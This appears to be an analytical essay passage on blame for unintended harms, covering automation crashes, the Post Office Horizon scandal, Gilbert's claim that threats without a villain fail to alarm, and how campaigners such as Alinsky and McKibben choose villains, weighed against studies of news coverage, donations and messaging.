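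Blaming the operator also seems to depend on the human being there to supervise. When studies compare a human driver with a machine driver, people often blame the machine more. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about drivers' mistakes and blamed machines more than humans for the same ones. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, people in another set of experiments also judged a crash to be more severe if automation had caused it, whether the victim was hurt or killed. This resembles harm magnification, except that nobody intended the harm in either version. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently. In the first two, participants put more blame on whichever one broke a norm, human or machine.

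People who supervise automated systems get blamed even when others know that the job is close to impossible. Highly trained pilots struggle to watch an autopilot for long periods. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people held drivers responsible for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that participants recognised how hard the task was but still mainly blamed the driver. Some said that a car is only a machine and shouldn't be blamed. Participants generally held the manufacturer less responsible than the driver too, so excusing the car did not shift the blame to the people who designed it.

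Full automation may stop people from blaming operators for failures of the whole system. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, people put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person, such as a supervisor, who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A clerk whose job is to approve an AI system's decisions could end up in the same position if the system becomes less accurate over time.

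In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and supervised its drivers badly, and that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Her case only partly fits Elish's idea because she was inattentive, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a car that nearly always drove itself.

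Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases. They recall that before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars, because the law attributed crashes to drivers. Cars became better at protecting people in crashes after regulators required it.

### When "the system" becomes an excuse

In what Perrow calls the quintessential system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong, including the designers and the managers. A manager facing a charge of negligence might therefore want the accident to be labeled normal. If investigators use that label too freely, they will clear people who deserve blame.

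Perrow used the term "system accident" sparingly. He denied that it applied to Chernobyl, *Challenger*, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill or the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. He wrote that designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in all four cases, and that the accidents were clearly avoidable. He also criticised Vaughan's account of *Challenger* for attributing too much to culture and too little to power.

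One of his own examples shows how a systemic harm that nobody wanted can still be traced to someone's decision. A large reinsurance company discovered that it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It hired more traders, and someone decided to cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors signed up riskier buildings to bring in more premiums. More fires and explosions followed, but the company still made more money, while the public bore the losses.

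This is therefore a good objection to explanations that stop at a word like "culture". It is weaker against better systemic explanations. Managers control budgets, staffing and equipment, so an investigator who traces the causes back from the control room should find more managers involved than one who stops at the operator.

### The Post Office and its computers

British subpostmasters, who run local post offices under contract, had to repay any money missing from their accounts. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as carelessness or theft, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having the problem. More than 900 people were convicted, most of them in prosecutions that the Post Office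 brought itself. Some went to prison, and others ruined themselves repaying money they had never owed.

Perrow's chart puts the post office among the simple, loosely coupled organisations, where he would least expect a system accident. But the British Post Office's Horizon system connected thousands of branches to software that subpostmasters could not inspect, even though they were responsible for the balance. Faulty code created apparent shortfalls, and investigators and prosecutors attributed them to dishonest subpostmasters.

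The story was public for years. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and one of them, Alan Bates, helped found a campaign group. The BBC broadcast an investigation in 2015. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained faults that could have caused the shortfalls. In April 2021, with a public inquiry already under way, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one day. Even so, courts had overturned fewer than a hundred convictions by the end of 2023.

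ITV showed the four-part drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* in the first week of January 2024. Within days, the Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, said she would return her honour from the Queen, and the prime minister promised a law to clear the convicted subpostmasters. Parliament passed it in May, quashing hundreds of convictions at once. This was unusual because courts normally decide whether to overturn convictions.

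The drama revealed very little about the software that reporters had not already published. It gave viewers victims to follow, including Jo Hamilton, a village subpostmaster who sees a shortfall double on her screen while she does what the helpline tells her. It also gave them a villain, Vennells. Because viewers saw both together, nobody can say how much of the reaction came from each.

A lot had also changed since the BBC's investigation in 2015. The 2019 judgment had established that the software was at fault, and the inquiry had spent many months questioning witnesses in public. In December 2023, before the broadcast, the government's advisers on compensation had called for all the convictions to be overturned. A general election was due within about a year. The drama probably brought the law about much sooner, but ministers could act quickly because judges, campaigners and reporters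 had already done most of the work.

A legal rule about computers helped cause the convictions but got much less attention. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could hardly provide that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. In January 2025, eight months after clearing the people convicted under the rule, the government asked for views on changing it.

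## Whether threats without an enemy fail to alarm

It is hard to get angry about a rule of evidence, which may be one reason so few people noticed the rule about computers. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert thinks people have the same trouble with global warming. In *If only gay sex caused global warming*, an essay for the *Los Angeles Times*, Gilbert (2006) wrote that nobody was worried about melting ice sheets flooding the World Trade Center site, because the flood would not involve "villains with box cutters". He thought this flood was more likely than another shoe bomb on an aeroplane. Yet the US government was spending billions of dollars a year to prevent terrorism and, by his account, essentially nothing to prevent global warming.

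### Gilbert's argument

Gilbert claimed that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that have four features, and that terrorism has all of them while global warming has none.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that a threat is more alarming when an agent intends it. Global warming has no such agent, or as he put it, it "lacks a mustache". He thought that because people depend on each other, they constantly think about what others want and plan, and so notice a small deliberate act more than a huge accident. In his view, this was why Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost no one in a normal year, than about influenza, which killed between a quarter and half a million people. He thought few people would remember the date if lightning had sent two airliners into a New York skyscraper.

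According to the essay, to alarm people, a threat should also offend their moral feelings. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has a moral rule about the chemistry of the atmosphere, so people can think global warming is bad without feeling insulted or disgusted.

Threats also cause less alarm when they are far off or develop gradually. People duck a baseball within milliseconds, but the ability to act on a danger that is decades away is recent in evolutionary terms and works badly. Los Angeles drivers grumbled as traffic thickened over several decades, but Gilbert thought they would have shut down the city if it had all come in one day. He concluded that global warming was happening too slowly to alarm people.

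Within days Gilbert's essay reached people worried about quite different dangers. On 5 July James Hughes of Trinity College posted it to a mailing list on existential risks, under the more sober heading "Brains tuned to respond to specific risk signals". About an hour later Tyler Emerson, who ran the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, forwarded it to SL4, a mailing list used by Eliezer Yudkowsky and other early thinkers about AI risk.

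The argument was also popular with people who work on climate and development. Center for Global Development's *Battling Our Brains* (2008) recommended a lecture in which Gilbert made the same case. *Evolutionary Psychology of Climate Change*, a post on Columbia University's State of the Planet, explained that climate change "lacks agency" and emerges from many diffuse interactions. One reader reasonably objected in the comments that Gilbert's ideas might explain why some people dismiss global warming, but not why others take it seriously. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and Swedes presumably have the same kind of brain as Americans.

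### Why terrorism and climate change are a poor comparison

Gilbert's essay gives examples but no experiments, and its main comparison can't show which of the four features matters. The table shows how the features apply to a few other threats.

| Threat | Has an enemy | Offends moral feeling | Immediate | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global warming, as it seemed in 2006 | No | No | No | No |
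| Earthquake | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Famine after a drought | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| New epidemic | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Terrorism and global warming differ in every column of the table, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in alarm is due to the missing enemy. Comparing earthquakes with famines is more useful, because neither has an enemy and they differ mainly in speed.

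The two threats also differ in how much they cost to fight, or are thought to cost. A year after Gilbert, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein took up the same puzzle in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). He pointed out that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was expected to. He thought Americans were roughly comparing costs and benefits, but that several habits of mind distorted the comparison. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example (the *availability heuristic*), and after September 2001 everyone could recall a terrorist attack. They also picture the worst outcome and forget how unlikely it is (*probability neglect*). Sunstein also mentioned outrage and short-sightedness.

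Of these, only outrage has much to do with an enemy. Sunstein expected Americans to support serious action on climate change if it seemed cheap enough, or if new information, perhaps a dramatic incident, persuaded them that they would benefit soon. Neither condition requires a villain, although campaigners have tried hard to find one. In 2022 Congress passed a law with hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy, mostly as subsidies, which voters resent less than taxes. Congress cut much of that support in 2025.

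Alarm about an enemy can also fade. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites polls by Herron and Jenkins-Smith on whether the government must stop terrorism even if it intrudes on some people's rights and privacy. Almost half of Americans strongly agreed in 2001, but by 2003 the figure was 30 per cent.

### What people die of and what they read about

Newspapers leave a record, so Gilbert's claim is easier to test on attention than on alarm. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with the coverage that each cause of death received in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. It included the twelve leading causes, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. The three outlets turned out to be surprisingly similar. These are the results for the *New York Times*:

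| Cause | Share of these deaths | Coverage relative to share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | About a tenth |
| Cancer | 27% | Less than a sixth |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 1.2 times |
| Homicide | Under 1% | 43 times |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | Over 18,000 times |

An earlier comparison by a student, Owen Shen, reported by Nieman Lab (2019), found that homicide's share of coverage was about 31 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's about 3,900 times. Shen used a different mix of newspapers, and the ratio is very sensitive to the number of deaths, so the difference between the two terrorism figures doesn't by itself show that editors have become far more interested in terrorism. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023 and got roughly an eighth of the coverage. With the same coverage in a year when it killed 3,000, about the toll of the September 11 attacks, the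 ratio would have been around 100.

The large gap in news coverage between terrorism and heart disease may support Gilbert less strongly than it seems to, because Our World in Data offers an explanation that doesn't mention intent, which is that news has to be new. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so an accurate headline would be the same every morning. A report of a rare death can name the person, show their picture and tell their story, and readers click on it.

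Nobody intends natural disasters, so they can test how far this explanation goes. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 of them between 1968 and 2002. According to Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017), American television networks covered about 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic events but only 3 per cent of food shortages. With other factors held constant, a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one. An African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a European one to have the same chance.

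More recent research also suggests that speed matters. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined how the media in one country cover disasters in another, and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires get much more attention than floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. According to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), dramatic pictures and personal ties between the two countries also increase coverage. Fetzer and Garg estimate that the German media would treat a storm that killed 62 people in Mexico much like one that killed 100 in Bangladesh.

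So suddenness and good pictures can produce an enormous gap in coverage even when neither threat has a villain. Intent may still matter. Homicide and fatal accidents make a fairer comparison than terrorism and heart disease, because most of them are sudden, and the *New York Times* gave homicide about 35 times as much coverage per death as fatal accidents. Some of this must be because homicide is rarer, and because many accidents are like an old person's fall at home. A murder also gives reporters more to write about, such as an arrest, charges, a trial and perhaps an appeal. An enemy may therefore attract attention partly because of what police and courts do, not only because of how the brain evolved.

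### A virus and a hole in the sky

There is good evidence that attention affects how much help people get. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. Since the Olympics don't reduce anyone's need, the researchers concluded that news coverage was driving the decisions. But these disasters had no villain, and some still received relief.

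COVID-19 is evidence against the idea that alarm requires an enemy. In the spring of 2020, governments told about half of the world's people to stay at home because of a virus, which has no intentions. Gilbert used influenza as an example of a deadly disease that people ignore because it is a "natural accident". But COVID-19 alarmed people far more than influenza does, and intent can't explain the difference. The new virus was unfamiliar, and it filled hospitals within weeks.

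Some people did give the pandemic an enemy. President Emmanuel Macron told the French six times in one speech on 16 March that they were at war, and others blamed China or Bill Gates. But Macron had announced school closures four days earlier, so the alarm came before his talk of war. The pandemic was also immediate and sudden, and Gilbert would have expected both qualities to frighten people. It therefore counts against his claim that threats without an enemy fail to alarm people more than it counts against the rest of his list.

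The response to ozone loss is harder to reconcile with the whole list. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in fridges and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer slowly and invisibly, and the people who bought these products meant no harm. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in 1974. The United States banned the chemicals from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it.

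Chemical companies could have been cast as villains, because they resisted regulation for years. But DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, and the ozone treaty depended more on its cooperation than on punishing it. People also had a personal reason to care, since a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer, and industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable price. This fits Sunstein's point about costs fairly well. However, this is only one treaty, and people discuss it so much because it went unusually well.

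### Giving to the victims

Donors seem to give less to victims when the harm has a villain. They might be expected to give more if people care more about such harm, particularly as people tend to judge intended harm to be larger. The British public gave £392 million to the official appeal after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. According to New Internationalist, appeals for victims of war raised £13.6 million for Darfur in 2007 and £19 million for Syria. These totals prove little by themselves, because the tsunami struck in a single day, just after Christmas, and killed many European tourists.

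Zagefka, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *Donating to disaster victims*, tested whether the cause of a disaster affects people's willingness to donate. In their study, 76 relatives of prospective students read about a storm that had flooded a tropical island and left people facing famine. In one version, the island's dams were well built but the storm was exceptionally strong. In the other, the dams were weak because officials had stolen some of the money for them. Willingness to donate averaged 5.31 out of 7 in the first version and 4.55 in the second.

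Their explanation draws on the psychologist Melvin Lerner's idea of a *belief in a just world*. People want to think that everyone gets what they deserve, and the suffering of innocent people threatens that belief, so they look for something the victims did wrong. Tsunami victims are hard to blame, but victims of a war might have taken part in it, and victims of a corrupt government might have voted for it. Donors who blame the victims even a little may also start to see them as lazy and less worth helping.

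A third study gave 115 students £3 in coins and let them donate any of it to famine victims. Those who read that war had caused the famine blamed the victims more than those who read that drought had caused it. Students who blamed the victims more also thought the victims were doing less to help themselves, and gave less. In a fourth study, everyone read that rebels had destroyed hundreds of villages, but accounts of what the villagers had done differed. People gave less real money if the villagers had supported a rival militia than if they had stayed neutral. Whether the villagers were already rebuilding affected how much people said they would give, but had no reliable effect on how much they gave.

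These experiments don't isolate the effect of intent. The officials on the island wanted the money, not the flood, and a donor might reasonably suspect that they would steal the aid too. The students who read about war were also reading about a place where aid is hard to deliver. And Gilbert was writing about fear for oneself, not sympathy for strangers. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a villain always increases donations. A villain can draw attention to a harm but also make its victims look less innocent.

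### What an experiment would have to vary

People do not ignore every threat that lacks an enemy, but they seem to ignore such threats most easily when they are also slow and familiar. Coverage of famines and heart disease supports this. An enemy may also make a threat more alarming than an otherwise similar threat without one, but that claim has weaker support and still needs a clean test.

One experiment came fairly close to testing this. In *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, students in San Diego County read about an imaginary disaster at a local theme park. The sixteen versions varied whether it was terrorism, whether it was an explosion or a release of disease, whether anyone had been negligent, and the number of casualties (0, 15 or 495). Terrorism and the type of disaster affected reactions most, and the number of casualties made little difference. That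 seems to fit Gilbert's argument, but the word "terrorism" suggests an organised group that may attack again, as well as intent. Motive had less influence on reactions in some other versions, which compared an accident with an ordinary crime.

Related work also does not isolate the effect of an enemy on fear. In *The Diffusion of Fear*, Burns and Slovic (2008) simulated a city's response to an accidental propane explosion, a bombing and an anthrax attack, each of which killed 500 people. Fear spread widely after the attacks, but the model's inputs made it very unlikely that the accident would cause more fear. Using survey results and conversations with emergency workers, Burns and Slovic set the "risk signal" at 1 for anthrax, 0.8 for the bomb and 0.3 for propane. They also assumed that investigators would need 60 days for the anthrax and only 10 for the propane. In *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*,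 Burns compared a radioactive bomb that killed 180 people with an earthquake that killed 195. The death tolls were similar, but radiation frightens people regardless of who releases it.

A better experiment would use the same danger for every reader, such as a chemical that gets into a town's water and makes 200 people ill. Some readers would learn that a worker put it there on purpose and has since died. Others would learn that a valve failed without warning and that the town has replaced it. All of them would see the same estimate of the chance that something similar will happen elsewhere. Half of each group would read that everyone fell ill in one night, and the other half that the illnesses built up over five years. The researchers would then ask how worried people are, whether they want to read more, and how much of a fixed budget they would spend on protecting other towns.

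With about 400 readers for each of the four versions, the study would have a good chance of detecting even a small effect of intent, whether the illnesses came overnight or over five years. If Gilbert is right that threats alarm people more when someone intends them, the poisoner should cause more alarm than the faulty valve at both speeds. If newspapers ignore heart disease mainly because it is slow and familiar, the valve should also cause plenty of alarm when everyone falls ill on the same night.

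## When campaigners choose a villain

Campaigners have to act before such an experiment is done. Many believe that people fight harder against an enemy, so they choose one when a harm has no obvious culprit. The best-known instructions for doing this are in Saul Alinsky's *Rules for Radicals* (1971). Alinsky spent three decades organising poor neighbourhoods in Chicago and other American cities.

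### Alinsky's thirteenth rule

The last of Alinsky's rules of tactics is "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it." It addresses the problem of Steinbeck's tenant, who had a rifle but could not tell whom to shoot. In a modern city, Alinsky wrote, everyone can refer a complaint to somebody else. When people criticised Chicago's mayor over the lack of black candidates for the Board of Education, the mayor said he had to choose from a committee's list, and the committee said the choice was the mayor's. Alinsky called this passing of the buck "somewhat legitimate", because responsibility in such a system really is divided, but nobody can run a campaign against divided responsibility.

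In Alinsky's method, the organiser picks one target and "freezes" it, ignoring everyone else who is to blame. The target must be a person, because Alinsky thought people could not work up enough hostility towards a corporation or a school administration. He cited the union leader John L. Lewis, whose organisation attacked Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, without naming the company. The last step is to polarise the conflict. A leader may privately think his side is 52 per cent right, but once the fight starts he has to act as if it is entirely right.

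In the 1960s, The Woodlawn Organization, a neighbourhood group that Alinsky had helped to build, campaigned against segregation in Chicago's schools and targeted the superintendent, Benjamin Willis. Alinsky later admitted that Willis could have made a good case for attacking the segregated neighbourhoods instead, since children went to their nearest school. Alinsky wrote that he still shivered at the thought of Willis saying this. Breaking up the neighbourhoods would have taken fifteen years, and the group did not have the power to begin.

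Alinsky was unusually frank about choosing targets partly by how vulnerable they were, which is not the same as how much harm they had done. Willis was not blameless, since he had put mobile classrooms at crowded black schools while white schools had empty places. But an organiser who chooses targets this way will sometimes attack a minor contributor and ignore a major one who is harder to reach.

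### Body bags and cigarettes

Anti-smoking campaigners had a real villain in the tobacco companies, which had spent decades hiding what they knew about smoking. In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, a charity created under the 1998 settlement between American states and the tobacco companies, launched a national advertising campaign called "truth" to tell teenagers that the industry was manipulating them. According to Stanford University, the campaign claimed to be neither for nor against smoking and said its mission was to "pull back the curtain" on the companies. In one early advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters.

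The companies had anticipated this, and the settlement barred the foundation from any "vilification" of a person or company. One manufacturer, Lorillard, accused the foundation of breaking that rule, but the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2006 that the advertisements did not amount to vilification.

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, estimated the campaign's effect. They used a survey of about 50,000 school students each spring from 1997 to 2002, and compared trends in smoking with how much of the advertising students could have seen. The share of students who smoked fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002, and they credited the campaign with about 22 per cent of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points. That is a lot of teenagers, but other things, such as higher cigarette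 prices, must account for most of the decline. One co-author, Cheryl Healton, also ran the foundation, as a conference abstract of the same research shows.

A randomised experiment described in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) had less encouraging results. The experiment increased advertising in some communities but not in others. Students in the communities with extra advertising were only slightly more aware of the campaign, and they did not differ significantly from other students on the outcomes the experiment was meant to test. When the researchers compared individual students instead, those who remembered seeing the advertisements often were less likely to start smoking, even after allowing for their earlier attitudes. But fewer than half of the original 34,740 students completed all three surveys,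 and teenagers who are turning against cigarettes may notice such advertisements more.

Philip Morris ran a campaign of its own, "Think. Don't Smoke", in which wholesome teenagers explained why they had chosen not to smoke. Students who remembered it were more likely to say they would smoke soon, though no more likely to start. The missing villain may not explain the result, because the two campaigns differed in almost every other way too, and some researchers suspected that the industry had picked messages that wouldn't work.

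The benefits may also have been temporary. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (2021) found no link between seeing the advertisements in the last year of school and starting to smoke by the age of 19 or 20. Florida had run its own "truth" campaign from 1998. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, report that smoking kept falling for a while after the Florida campaign ended, but had risen by 2006 among those aged 16 or older. The national campaign probably did reduce smoking, but it is unknown how much the villain contributed, because nobody ran advertisements with the same jokes and body bags but no villain.

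### An enemy for the climate movement

Gilbert complained in 2006 that global warming had no villain. Six years later Bill McKibben, a writer and founder of the campaign group 350.org, cast the fossil-fuel industry as one in *Rolling Stone*. *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* (McKibben, 2012) based its argument on three numbers. Governments had agreed to keep warming below two degrees Celsius. To have a reasonable chance of that, the world could release only about 565 more gigatons of carbon dioxide by mid-century. But burning the proven reserves of fossil-fuel companies, and of countries that act like them, would release 2,795 gigatons. About four-fifths of the reserves would have to stay in the ground, yet investors had already valued the companies' shares as if the fuel would be burned.

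McKibben thought appeals to individuals had failed because nearly everyone benefits from cheap fuel, so it was "like trying to build a movement against yourself". He argued that rapid change needed a movement, and that "movements require enemies". He called the fossil fuel industry Public Enemy Number One and singled out Rex Tillerson, the chief executive of Exxon, saying no man on the planet was more reckless.

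McKibben considered the tractor driver's objection, that companies like these are closer to automatons than to people with free will and must keep digging wherever there is a profit. He first replied, not very seriously, that the Supreme Court treats companies as people of a sort. His better answer was that oil companies spend heavily on politics to keep their right to dump carbon dioxide for free, so they help create the incentive they respond to.

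Yet he wanted a price on carbon, with the money going back to citizens in monthly cheques, and his remedy punished nobody. He used the villain to recruit people to a campaign for changing an incentive.

That November McKibben began a national speaking tour, which The Rumpus (2012) covered, and students began pressing universities to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. Common Dreams (2012) reported that the essay was popular with readers but had little effect on the mainstream press. By 2023 more than 1,500 institutions had promised to sell at least some of these shares. Together they owned assets worth about $40 trillion, most of which was never in oil. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who analysed American news coverage of climate change in these years, found that divestment itself made limited headway but that milder ideas such as a carbon tax got more attention and came to seem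 more respectable. If they are right, naming a villain helped draw attention to a systemic remedy, though Congress still hasn't passed a carbon tax.

### Experiments that add a villain

Some political scientists study policy arguments as stories. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) sets out their approach, in which a policy story has a setting, a plot, characters (heroes, villains and victims) and a moral, which is usually the policy the teller wants.

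*Fracking Bad Guys* reports an experiment with 1,145 people in Oregon and Arkansas about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking rock with high-pressure fluid. Everyone read a list of facts, and three of the four groups also read a story, with each group's story written to suit a different political outlook. The stories changed how people felt about the villains but not about the other characters, and they had no direct effect on which policies people preferred. People who reacted more strongly to the villain also differed in their views on policy. The researchers report this as an indirect effect of the stories, but it relies on mediation analysis, which has the same weakness here as in the work on harm magnification.

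In an earlier experiment with about 1,500 Americans, Jones (2013), in *Cultural Characters and Climate Change*, found that stories influenced how people saw the risk of climate change, particularly through their feelings about the hero. *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* also suggests that a story can build support with a hero instead of a villain. People who read about someone who helped the environment on purpose scored 4.53 out of 7 for support for climate policies, against 4.22 in a control group. Those who read about someone who helped by accident scored 4.31, which was not reliably different from the control group. So intention may matter in stories about good deeds too.

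Other attempts had little or no effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Peterson, Zanocco and Smith-Walter (2022) tested two stories about COVID-19, and neither changed support for the official health guidelines. In other studies, telling Americans that political elites ignore what citizens want did not change support for climate policies, and telling them that a police killing was part of a wider pattern of racial bias had almost no effect on views of policing.

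These results give little support for using villains, but they are not a fair test. The fracking stories added a villain, a hero, a plot and a moral to a list of facts, so the villain's effect can't be separated from the rest. A single reading also can't reproduce the effect of years of campaigning, and McKibben wanted an enemy to get sympathisers onto the streets, not to convert people who had never thought about carbon.

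### The devil shift

Campaigners can also come to believe their own exaggerations. The political scientist Paul Sabatier and two colleagues, who were studying a long fight over building around Lake Tahoe, expected people in bitter disputes to judge their opponents' motives and behaviour more harshly than others in the same field do. They also expected them to overestimate their opponents' power and underestimate their own. In 1987 they named this pattern the *devil shift*.

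One explanation is that people remember defeats better than victories. Each defeat looks to them like proof of the other side's strength, and they conclude that the other side must also be wicked, since reasonable people would have seen the merits of the case. The other side reasons the same way, so a campaign that personalises its target gives the target's supporters fresh evidence of how vicious the campaigners are.

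Researchers who use the Narrative Policy Framework measure something similar by counting. If a group presents itself as the hero *H* times in its documents and its opponents as villains *V* times, its score is:

(*H* − *V*) / (*H* + *V*)

On a scale from −1 (all devil) to +1 (all angel), a group that mentions its own heroism 10 times and its opponents' villainy 30 times scores −0.5. The score describes what a group writes, not whether it is mistaken, so a tenants' group whose landlord really was setting fire to the building would score close to −1.

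Opponents do sometimes behave like villains. Alinsky wrote that a company he was organising against arranged burglaries of his home and then his office, and that the burglars took only the files about the company.

### "Losing Earth"

On 5 August 2018 the *New York Times Magazine* gave a whole issue to one article, "Losing Earth" by Nathaniel Rich. It covers the years from 1979 to 1989, when scientists already understood the main facts about global warming and American politicians had not yet divided over it. Rich argued that neither the oil industry nor the Republican Party was to blame for that decade's failure to act, and concluded that "human nature has brought us to this place."

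Rich's central scene is a meeting in 1980 at a pink hotel on the Florida coast, where officials and experts gathered to recommend a policy. According to Emily Atkin's article in The New Republic, an economist asked early on, "Do we care?", meaning how much people valued the future. Three days later the group had agreed on almost nothing, with no lobbyist to blame. In Nieman Storyboard's *A conversation with Nathaniel Rich on "Losing Earth"*, Rich said that the piece would have been much easier to write with a villain all the way through, but "That's the Hollywood version." He still condemned the industry, calling its later conduct "purely sociopathic".

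Critics began replying before the printed magazine was out. Corporate Accountability's *"Losing Earth" misses the mark* (2018) criticized the article for excusing big polluters. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *Musing about Losing Earth*, remarked that it blamed human nature "rather than any actual humans". Atkin collected more specific objections. Robinson Meyer of *The Atlantic* pointed to Rich's own reporting that the Reagan administration had cut climate research and expanded coal mining on public land. Ben Franta, then a doctoral student in the history of science, added that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, was publicly playing down the danger as early as 1980. Cities and states were suing oil companies over climate damage, and Mother Jones' *The Times Fails to Name and Shame Climate Villains* (2018) suggested the article could help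 either side in court.

In *Capitalism Killed Our Climate Momentum, Not "Human Nature"*, Naomi Klein (2018) blamed capitalism instead, arguing that the chance to act came just as free-market ideas were at their most powerful. The economics blog Angry Bear agreed with much of her criticism of Rich but thought "capitalism" was as vague an explanation as "human nature". That is a bit unfair, since free-market politics can at least be tied to a specific period and to people who supported it. But Klein does cast an abstraction as the opponent, much like Tilly's "Them".

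Rich's example of the Florida hotel shows that people can fail to act without anyone stopping them, which a history that begins with the industry's propaganda of the 1990s will miss. But "human nature" can't be the explanation, because people agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987, during the same decade. Rich's conclusion also depends heavily on his choice of dates. Companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, their main organisation for fighting climate policy, in 1989, just as his story ends. The story also ends with a person making a decision. At a conference in the Netherlands that November, the American delegation, under pressure from President Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, helped to defeat a binding limit on emissions.

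### Injustice without wrongdoers

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young explained how a serious wrong can happen without a wrongdoer. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother whose landlord is selling the building. Sandy can't afford a flat near her job, so she buys a car in order to live further away, but then she doesn't have the three months' rent that a new landlord wants in advance. She and her children are about to become homeless, even though the landlords and agents she dealt with all obeyed the law and mostly treated her decently.

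Young called this *structural injustice*. She thought blame was the right response when someone had done wrong, but it didn't fit Sandy's case. In her view, everyone who takes part in the housing market shares a responsibility to help change it in the future, and people with more power or privilege have a greater responsibility. She also thought that public blame makes people defensive and eager to point at someone else. Alinsky had noticed the same reaction in Chicago, but he concluded that campaigners should single out a person to blame.

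McKeown doubts that there are any pure cases of injustice without a culprit, and replies that Young understates how much the powerful are to blame. In some cases, powerful people or organisations could put an injustice right and don't. In others, they deliberately keep it going because they profit from it. For example, a landlords' association that lobbies against new housing knows that a shortage raises rents.

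McKeown's distinction helps settle the quarrel over "Losing Earth", because a harm can change from one kind to another. In 1979 global warming came fairly close to Young's description. Once the companies understood it and paid to keep others confused, some of them were knowingly sustaining it. George Mason University's *New study examines fossil fuel industry communication and its public impacts*, which summarises a review of 64 studies, reports that fossil-fuel companies also use strategies that shift responsibility for climate action onto others. Drivers contributed by buying petrol, but that doesn't excuse the companies.

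### What a villain costs

Choosing a villain can make it harder to reach a deal. Narrative Transformation Lab quotes James Jasper and two co-authors: "Villains cannot be reformed; they must be eradicated." DuPont might not have backed the ozone treaty if every environmentalist had sworn to destroy the company. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, argue that hostility between political parties is largely a form of blame, and they cite research linking that hostility to unwillingness to compromise. If so, a campaign that makes one party's donors the villain may lose that party's voters. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a trial of eleven messages in 60 countries, offers weak evidence of this. The message designed to stir negative emotions lowered conservatives' support for climate policy more than liberals'. The difference was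 tiny, and the message was not specifically about a villain.

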